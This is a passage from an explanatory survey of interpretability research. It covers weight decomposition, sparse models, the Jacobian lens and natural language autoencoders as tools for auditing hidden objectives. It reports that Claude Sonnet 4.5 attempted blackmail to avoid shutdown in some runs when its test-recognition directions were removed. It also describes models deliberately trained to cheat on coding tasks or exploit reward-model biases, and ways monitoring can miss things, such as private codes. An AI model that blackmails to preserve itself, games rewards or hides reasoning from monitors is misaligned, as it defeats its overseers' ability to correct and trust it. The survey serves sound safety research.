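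Engels and colleagues found that changing the circle of months changes a model's answers to questions like this. The answers would change even if the model does the addition elsewhere, because it must identify the starting month before it can convert it. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses a representation without showing what the network does with it.

### Splitting the weights

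Circuit tracing explains a substitute for the MLP blocks. Parameter decomposition works on the original weights instead. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Given an activation h, a component uvᵀ outputs (v·h)u, which is u scaled by how far h extends along v. The method can use more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms whose directions overlap.

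A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looks for one in which each input needs only a few components, and removing any combination of the others leaves the output almost unchanged. The requirement covers every combination because components can cancel out. If one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both has no effect, so a test that only removed them together would discard both. Removing just one shifts the output by 3, so the full requirement keeps both. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training an adversarial search looks for the ones that change the output most.

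Applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method found 9,972 components in use, of which about 205 mattered at any one token. Most had recognisable roles. Components in attention layers often spanned several heads, which helps with the part of the computation that attribution graphs tend to omit. In a demonstration, editing one component changed the emoticons the model predicted.

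The decomposition is still inaccurate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components that each input needed, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12% of its training. When they removed the other components partially, by random amounts, it did about as well as it had after 27%. A stronger adversarial search could also find combinations of removals that destroyed the output. They argue that requiring perfect resistance to such a search would be too strict, because it can line up many small, harmless bits of interference that would normally cancel out.

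Explaining only some inputs takes less computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, split off the components that handle a chosen set of inputs and leave the rest of each matrix as a single remainder. They extracted the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, a language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

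They also used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its embeddings. It had learned to complete common lines of Python code, ending "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". When they exchanged the output directions of two components, the model swapped these completions, with almost no effect on other text. This is strong evidence that they had found part of the mechanism, because nothing in the method's training rewarded such a swap. But they tried only two pairs of components, and they warn that the method can miss backup mechanisms. An auditor using it to remove a dangerous behaviour could therefore leave a second copy in place.

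Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed only one attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. They trained the components to reproduce the matrix's output and tied each one to a feature in the activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge could pick out an unrelated example from a component's examples 62% of the time. With their version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the rate was 20%, no better than chance. However, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. Their components are easier to interpret but less certain to match how the computation is divided among the original weights.

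### Training networks with few connections

Another option is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then removed parts of each model until only the parts needed for a simple task remained. Across 20 tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

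One circuit of nine connections determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark and another records its type. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. The model determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. A longer list should therefore weaken the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure on new inputs is a harder test than reproducing behaviour already observed.

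OpenAI's team estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. They found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they consider training a frontier model this way infeasible. They suggest using sparse models to learn which circuits to look for in larger ones, or training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary model on a narrow topic such as deception. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. It used the OpenAI team's coding model and other small networks.

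### How much of a frontier model has a mechanistic account

These methods cover large models only in part, and whole models only when they are small:

| Method | Largest model | What it covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Selected prompts | A transcoder with 30 million features, plus analysis by hand |
| Full parameter decomposition | 67 million parameters | All 24 matrices outside the embeddings | About 14 times the computation of the CSS version |
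| Targeted parameter decomposition | 85 million parameters, without embeddings | Two lines of Python | 30,000 training steps |
| Decomposition of one matrix | Qwen-3-8B | One attention matrix | Training on 2 billion tokens |
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Simple coding tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model |

None of these studies measures what share of a frontier model's behaviour has a mechanistic account, and any percentage would depend on how one counts behaviours. The success rate of about a quarter for Haiku can't serve as an estimate because it applies to prompts the researchers chose, and even the successful graphs leave out much of the computation.

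A strict standard requires an account that traces the computation from the weights to the output and correctly predicts what happens on new inputs. The bracket-counting circuit comes close, but it belongs to a tiny model trained for readability. Probably almost none of the computation in frontier models has been explained to this standard. A looser standard, which accepts partial explanations backed by interventions, would include arithmetic, line breaks and the harm-pressure result in Haiku. These cover only a few of the model's many abilities, and Haiku dates from 2024.

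An auditor looking for a hidden objective may not have even one prompt that reveals it, and bigger transcoders or decompositions that need less compute would not remove this further obstacle. An attribution graph explains only what a model did on a particular prompt, and a targeted decomposition explains only what it does on inputs someone selected. In the harm-pressure study, the researchers already had a set of prompts that drew wrong answers about half the time.

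## What does the Jacobian lens reveal about unspoken reasoning?

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work for each prompt. It takes less work to translate intermediate activations into words and look for steps that don't appear in the model's output. The final matrix in every language model, which scores each token in the vocabulary, can do part of this translation.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

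The logit lens applies that matrix to an earlier layer. If h is the residual vector there, U is the final matrix and norm is the rescaling step that comes before it, the readout is

softmax(U norm(h))

where softmax converts scores into probabilities. This is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The logit lens works well in late layers. Earlier layers may represent the same concept along different directions, so applying the final matrix to them often gives meaningless word fragments.

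The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this mismatch. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose the activation at layer l and position t changes by a small amount δ. The change passes through the rest of the network and shifts the final residual vector z, both at that position and at later ones. For a small enough δ, the shift is approximately a matrix times δ. This matrix is the Jacobian, and its entries give the effect of each coordinate of h on each coordinate of z. The team computed Jacobians on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and averaged them over all passages, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards:

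Jₗ = average of ∂z(t′)/∂hₗ(t)

The readout is then

softmax(U norm(Jₗhₗ))

which ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to say each token, now or later. If Jₗ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general effect on what the model says from its effect in one prompt. Suppose strengthening a direction raises the score for "eight" by 1.0 and the score for "spider" by 0.6 in a question about legs. In a question about webs, it raises "silk" by 1.0 and "spider" by 0.6. The average increase is 0.5 each for "eight" and "silk" and 0.6 for "spider", so the lens associates the direction with "spider".

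*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

An older method, the tuned lens, also uses one linear map per layer, but it trains each map to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to skip to the answer. On one prompt whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from early on. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains the difference in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of three outside reviews that Anthropic invited and published.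 A trained map can learn that activations about Mars usually lead to "red" and output the answer early. A Jacobian measures only the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to set off the further processing that produces the answer.

### The J-space

The lens gives each token its own direction at every layer, namely the matching row of UJₗ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so mixtures of these directions could produce almost any activation. In practice, only a few are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that have the form

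a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with no negative a

where each v is a lens direction and k is usually at most 25. In a plane with three lens directions and k = 1, the J-space would be three rays from the origin instead of the whole plane. The nearest point in the J-space to an activation is that activation's J-space component.

In the middle layers, a typical activation contains about 25 active lens directions. Beyond that number, adding another lens direction improves the approximation of the activation no more than adding a random direction would. Together, the active directions explain at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain. Most of what the model represents therefore lies outside the J-space, including much of the information it uses to keep track of grammar.

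There are fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several directions can describe the same thing. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the lens's top 25 at one layer or another, and only one or two appeared at a single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all of the animals appeared after the model had read the first few, including ones the list had not yet mentioned.

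### Changing an intermediate step

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. At successively later layers, the lens showed "arithmetic", "nine" and "seven", none of which appeared in the output.

These words might still be by-products of a computation that happens elsewhere. To check, the researchers measured how much of an activation lay along each of two lens directions, then exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" and "ant" changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6.

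Across 50 prompts that required two steps of recall, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the direction for "ant" worked only because it already contained some of the direction for "6", both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. Nanda finds this evidence persuasive, although the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts in his own replication.

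A further test found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. The researchers split each direction into its J-space component, which held only about 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. They then tried the swaps on 90 prompts:

| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Lens directions | 60% |
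| J-space component only | 61% |
| Remainder only | 28% |
| Remainder only, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The small J-space component accounted for most of the effect. The remainder's effect also came mainly through the J-space, because later layers used the remainder to rebuild the concept there.

The intermediate results of longer calculations appeared in the right order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last layers. Patching in average activations for other numbers, which doesn't require the lens, changed the answer at about the same depths.

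In Sonnet 4.5, replacing "doubled" with "tripled" on the same problem changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 for other numbers had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space. The lens can therefore show some steps in a calculation without showing how the model gets from one to the next.

Swaps were less reliable in a broader test that applied the same change to several questions about one concept. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent, which would be expected if different computations use the same representation. But only 76 of 192 swaps put the right new answer first. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, while swaps of number words never did. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that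 don't match the lens's directions for number words.

### What the model can do without the J-space

Sonnet 4.5 can use a piece of information without using its J-space representation. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language a passage was in, it answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

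The researchers found a similar result for character counting, which the last section described in an older Claude model. When Sonnet only had to break a line, the count didn't appear in the J-space, and swapping numbers there didn't change the line break. When the researchers asked Sonnet how long the line was, the count appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

The researchers then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active lens directions at each token position, across a band of layers. They spared the directions for any word the model was about to say, so that the test would target its reasoning and not its speech. At the heaviest setting, two-step recall fell almost to zero. The suppression hardly affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. Translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell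 well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model solved school maths problems much more reliably if it could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to keep in the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the pattern as one where flexible reasoning gets worse while automatic processing remains intact. The results fit this description only loosely. Performance also fell sharply on TriviaQA, a quiz that mostly asks for single facts, even though the researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will use it.

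The division resembles the one in global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when a limited workspace broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. The researchers present the J-space as a functional counterpart of this workspace, but a transformer lacks the recurrent loops that the theory describes in the brain. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also says that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

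If a model reasons with things it could say, changing what it would say should change how it acts. To test this, the researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks and trained it to answer questions about what honesty required. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the trained model's score to 0.22, while the same change left the untrained model's score at 0.25. In a second test, on deceptive role-play, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement. Nanda considers this weak evidence for the J-space in particular, because other theories could have motivated the same training method.

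### Signs that Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test

The same researchers used the lens on Sonnet 4.5 in a well-known safety test. The model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

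The team then removed the lens directions for 28 words and word fragments related to testing, including "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran each version of the model 180 times, 30 times on each of six prompts:

| | Unchanged | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the situation was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most runs without these directions, the model still refused, usually on ethical grounds. Recognising the test may therefore explain part of its good behaviour, but not all of it.

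Nanda's simpler explanation is that removing a word's direction may only stop the model from outputting the word. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a model that has just written "this is a test" will probably behave differently from one that hasn't, regardless of what either represents internally. He suspects that banning the words from the output would also make the model mention the test much less often. Comparing blackmail rates under such a ban with those in the original experiment would help distinguish the two explanations.

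Silence alone doesn't seem to explain the result, and Nanda also expects some real effect. The unchanged model never mentioned a test in about 52 of its 180 runs, and none of those runs involved blackmail. If silence alone caused blackmail at the rate seen after the removal, about four of them should have. However, the silent runs may have come mostly from prompts that were less likely to lead to blackmail. The list of removed directions also included "testing" but not "test", the word the model typically used. This omission counts only slightly against Nanda's explanation, because the directions for the two words probably overlap.

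### Two deliberately misaligned models

The lens also detected signs of misalignment that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model had been trained on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, and had then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, made each response begin with "I", and applied the lens to that token. The lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which hardly ever appeared for a normal model.

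These words were already common after the model was trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning began, so they may partly reflect the documents' content rather than an intention to cheat on the request at hand. Nanda is not very impressed by this case because he suspects misalignment this broad is easy to detect.

He finds the second case much more impressive. This model's hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it believed reward models scored such recipes higher. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared for a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens didn't show them.

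Nanda cautions that training a model on a narrow objective may make it represent the objective's topic all the time, which a naturally misaligned model might not do. The researchers also knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them on lists where most of the other words were ordinary, such as "assistant" and "chat".

### What the lens can miss or mislabel

The lens can only show concepts that have their own token. When a question required the model to think of photosynthesis, the lens showed only "phot". An extension called the template lens builds a direction for each of about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from passages that stop just before the word. Using this method to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes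 shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

A further extension, the oracle lens, uses two extra trained models to produce short phrases. On the blackmail prompt, it produced "expose his affair and", while the J-lens produced only fragments such as "black". Its output is therefore closer to that of natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences.

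Even an accurate word can be ambiguous, because a list of words doesn't show how they relate to one another. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.5 was processing search results that an auditor had fabricated, and also when Opus 4.6 was itself fabricating a software bug. An auditor who saw only the word couldn't tell whether the model had detected a deception or was planning one.

In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens gives mostly noise. The model may not yet have formed concepts it could put into words, or the lens may fail to find them. The average Jacobian has to summarise many more layers of computation there, so it is likely to be less accurate.

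A more serious problem for auditing is that the model can do well-practised tasks without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a thoroughly trained harmful behaviour might also bypass it, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. A readout with no suspicious words is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

### Replications and newer versions

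Nanda's team replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B. They also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of prose that turned out to be the start of a poem. Steering against these tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out the context, although the team calls this finding preliminary. A single Chinese token can hold a whole phrase, so a model with an English vocabulary might represent the same idea but have no single token for it that the lens could show.

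Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and to produce many false positives. He would use it to generate hypotheses about strange behaviour, then test them with other methods. One user's experiment on Qwen2.5-7B partly supports this caution. The user tried to detect when the model followed hints without mentioning them. A detector based on the lens scored 0.746 and one based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the user had required in advance. On control inputs with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, which the user counted as chance, so in this test at least it didn't produce many false signs of concealment.

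A reported failure to replicate the method on GPT-2 is harder to interpret. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues found that it was also worse at this in Claude, but they don't consider that a defect because the J-lens is meant to find intermediate steps, not predict the output.

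The J-lens also did worse on GPT-2 at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is a more relevant test because the method takes future tokens into account. But neither test measured whether the lens can find an unspoken intermediate such as "spider", and the models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, may be too small to do much reasoning of this kind. The results are a good reason not to assume that the lens works on small models, but they are weak evidence about large ones.

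Two newer versions of the lens calculate the Jacobians differently. The R-lens is meant to improve readouts in early layers and uses layerwise relevance propagation, an alternative to ordinary gradients for tracing an output back to its causes. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which Kola Ayonrinde developed with Jack Lindsey in its fellows programme. It also uses layerwise relevance propagation. The original lens averages Jacobians over token positions, some of which contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens instead groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and combines these using learned weights, which mostly discard the noisy groups. It also filters out words that appear spuriously.

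In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. It uses a single linear map per layer, so researchers can substitute it for the original. Its readout is still a ranked list of tokens, so a better Jacobian alone can't show whether "fake" refers to something the model has noticed or something it is about to do.

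## Can a second model describe activations in plain language?

A full sentence could clarify an ambiguous word like "fake" in a J-lens readout. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train a language model to write such sentences about another model's activations. Because nobody knows the correct descriptions, they reward the model for descriptions from which a third model can rebuild the activation.

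### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target, the model under study.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's starting vector with a scaled copy of the target's activation h. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of four or five short passages, without seeing the text that the target was processing. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads the explanation and produces a vector ĥ. Training tries to minimise the average of

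‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial way of writing.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7.

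An untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both parts on these guesses gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for NLAs of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

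### Testing an explanation by editing it

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time.

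Because the edited text contained "mouse", the vector might have just promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, Opus almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a vector that made odd answers much more common and worked better than a random vector. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

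SAE features also generally supported the explanations, and the audit of Opus 4.6 checked some hypotheses against attribution graphs and training data. These checks support only the claims they test, so other details in an explanation can still be wrong. The explanations of the couplet, for example, also quoted earlier lines that were never in the prompt.

### How often the explanations are false

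Researchers call these inventions confabulations. For claims about the input text, they can measure how often this happens by checking the claims against the text. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

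A claim in an explanation was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though only on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for recurring themes and distrust single details. They can't test this rule on claims about what the model was thinking, because nobody can look up the right answer.

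Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, examined how much reconstruction depends on truth. They trained an ordinary NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and another that started from deliberately false statements:

| | Started from Claude's best guesses | Started from false statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true of the text | 7.6% | 0.7% |

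Reinforcement learning had also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. Before that stage, 21% of its claims were true. This is probably because the part of an explanation about the final token matters most for reconstruction. Even the false explanations usually quoted that token correctly, and an NLA trained to write only that part reached an FVE of 0.67. Training does remove material that carries no information. When Zhang and Turner added a demand for the destruction of Carthage to every starting explanation, the demand disappeared within 100 training steps.

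Their NLAs were small and much less truthful than Anthropic's, so the percentages may not carry over. But the Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims despite its lower FVE of 0.61, which is further evidence that a higher FVE doesn't always mean more truthful descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies the activation. A false description can do that, just as "the woman with the martini" can pick out the right guest at a party even if she is drinking water.

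*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative. The reconstruction from a released Qwen NLA clearly depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information known to be in the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic, which suggests that many of the specifics were never in the activation and that the verbalizer added them.

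### Private codes

Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, and its reconstructor had learned to reverse the swap. The reconstruction would be as good as before, but every human reader would be misled. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general case. Let AV be the verbalizer, AR the reconstructor and σ any consistent way of exchanging texts. Then

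AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

so the score is the same for every σ. No reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader learns the truth. The proof doesn't show that trained NLAs use such codes, and starting from ordinary English makes them less likely. Some of Anthropic's early runs without that start did degenerate into garbled text while their FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. These tests would catch a code that depends on exact wording or order. They are less suited to detecting a code in which a false statement stands for something else, because a paraphrase keeps the false statement.

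Dingeto found codes of that kind in all five standard training runs on artificial texts whose true content was known. To test for them, Dingeto gave the explanations to a separately trained reconstructor. Reconstruction depended on 53 to 89% of the coded statements with the original reconstructor but only 8 to 23% with the separate one, while true statements kept their effect on reconstruction.

Denamganaï made a similar swap between two released NLAs, one for Gemma and one for Qwen. Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's on Qwen's explanations, so there was no sign of a private code in those explanations. Gemma's reconstructor did somewhat better than Qwen's on Gemma's explanations, which suggests that these rely partly on conventions specific to Gemma's NLA.

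### Guessing from the text

An activation contains information about the text that produced it. A verbalizer could therefore recover the gist of the text and add plausible comments, as any reader might, without detecting anything about how the target model processed it. This problem is known as text inversion, and it affects older methods too. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model could do well on some earlier benchmarks from the input text alone.

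Anthropic's NLAs sometimes quote the input but can't copy all of it, because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages were longer. This limit doesn't rule out guesses based on the input. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on most of their benchmark tasks.

Better evidence comes from cases where the text can't supply the answer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave identical text to three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The same verbalizer produced three different answers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) added and subtracted activations, as in "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy". The explanations mostly named the expected result and rarely the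 subtracted word. No text had produced these vectors, so the verbalizer must have been responding to the vectors themselves.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the target for this purpose. The prompt contains a placeholder and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, the oracle's own activation r at the placeholder becomes

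r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

which adds the target's activation h, rescaled to the length of r.

The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about a system prompt the target had received, such as what tone it required. Others are yes-or-no questions made from existing classification datasets. In the rest, the task is to name the tokens just before or after the activation. Earlier decoders in the LatentQA line of work were trained on narrower sets, such as the system-prompt questions alone, and training on the broader mixture usually gave better results. On models trained to hide a secret word, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

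An oracle learns from correct answers, but only to questions that researchers can already answer from the text or a dataset. When an auditor asks why a model refused a request, the oracle has to generalise from those easier questions. An NLA can train on any activation, but its training doesn't reward a true statement over a false one from which the activation can be reconstructed equally well.

A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model believes the user is Russian, an oracle could say yes because the question made it plausible. An NLA gets no such cue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, using a minimal recipe, simple rewording shifted scores by up to 10%, and the oracles gave confident but made-up explanations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes some of the weaknesses to flawed training data, and proposes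 using better conversations and activations from several layers.

### Tests where the answer is known

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group, a writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The explanations therefore brought out information in Qwen's activations that Qwen couldn't readily report. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen, so the explanations may matter less when a stronger model is available.

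Denamganaï tested whether explanations help a reader reject false accounts. A language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that also included up to eight false ones, each with one or two claims changed. In the scores below, 0% means the evidence helped no more than evidence from another conversation, and 100% means perfect performance.

| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Transcript of the conversation | 92 to 100% |
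| NLA explanation, Gemma 3 12B | About 25% |
| Activation oracle's answer, Gemma 3 12B | 19% |
| NLA explanation, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| Word list from the logit lens | At most 7% |

Explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. The oracle's score probably understates what oracles can do, because this oracle received only the request "Describe this text" and an activation from a layer it hadn't trained on. One activation near the end of a conversation may also lack some of the relevant details.

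A quick outside test of three open NLAs gave mostly negative results. The models had to answer competition maths problems immediately, and the NLAs described the last activation before the answer. The NLAs' explanations sometimes mentioned a sensible method, but they rarely showed coherent reasoning and didn't reliably predict the answer.

One of the best cases shows how hard such results are to interpret. Asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The explanation of its activations mentioned Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561, and steering with a corrected explanation changed the answer to 6. But Claude Opus 4.7 could guess the same mistake from the question and the wrong answer. Across 65 such problems, steering with the vector from the same problem fixed 11 answers, and steering with a vector from another problem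 fixed 10.

### Explaining why a model did something

Auditors often want to know what caused an answer, and NLA explanations have been consistently weak at showing this. Denamganaï put hints in prompts, then reran the models without them to find out which answers the hints had changed. A linear probe could detect a hint's effect in the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood reports that two released NLAs could mention an influence but not whether it had changed the outcome. Bazzani and Mossing found that performance on a similar task stopped improving early in training, and suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against that explanation, at least for the two models tested.

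Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. They asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Giving the agent an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE did not improve its predictions over the transcript alone. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

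### Training for truth

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check each explanation against the text and added its score to the reward. When they did this throughout training, the explanations contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA made up university names, while the supervised one described an "academic event" in a "likely university setting". Adding the score only for the last 50 steps made claims more accurate with much less vagueness. The check covered only claims about the text, however, so the reward did not directly encourage accurate claims about the model's reasoning.

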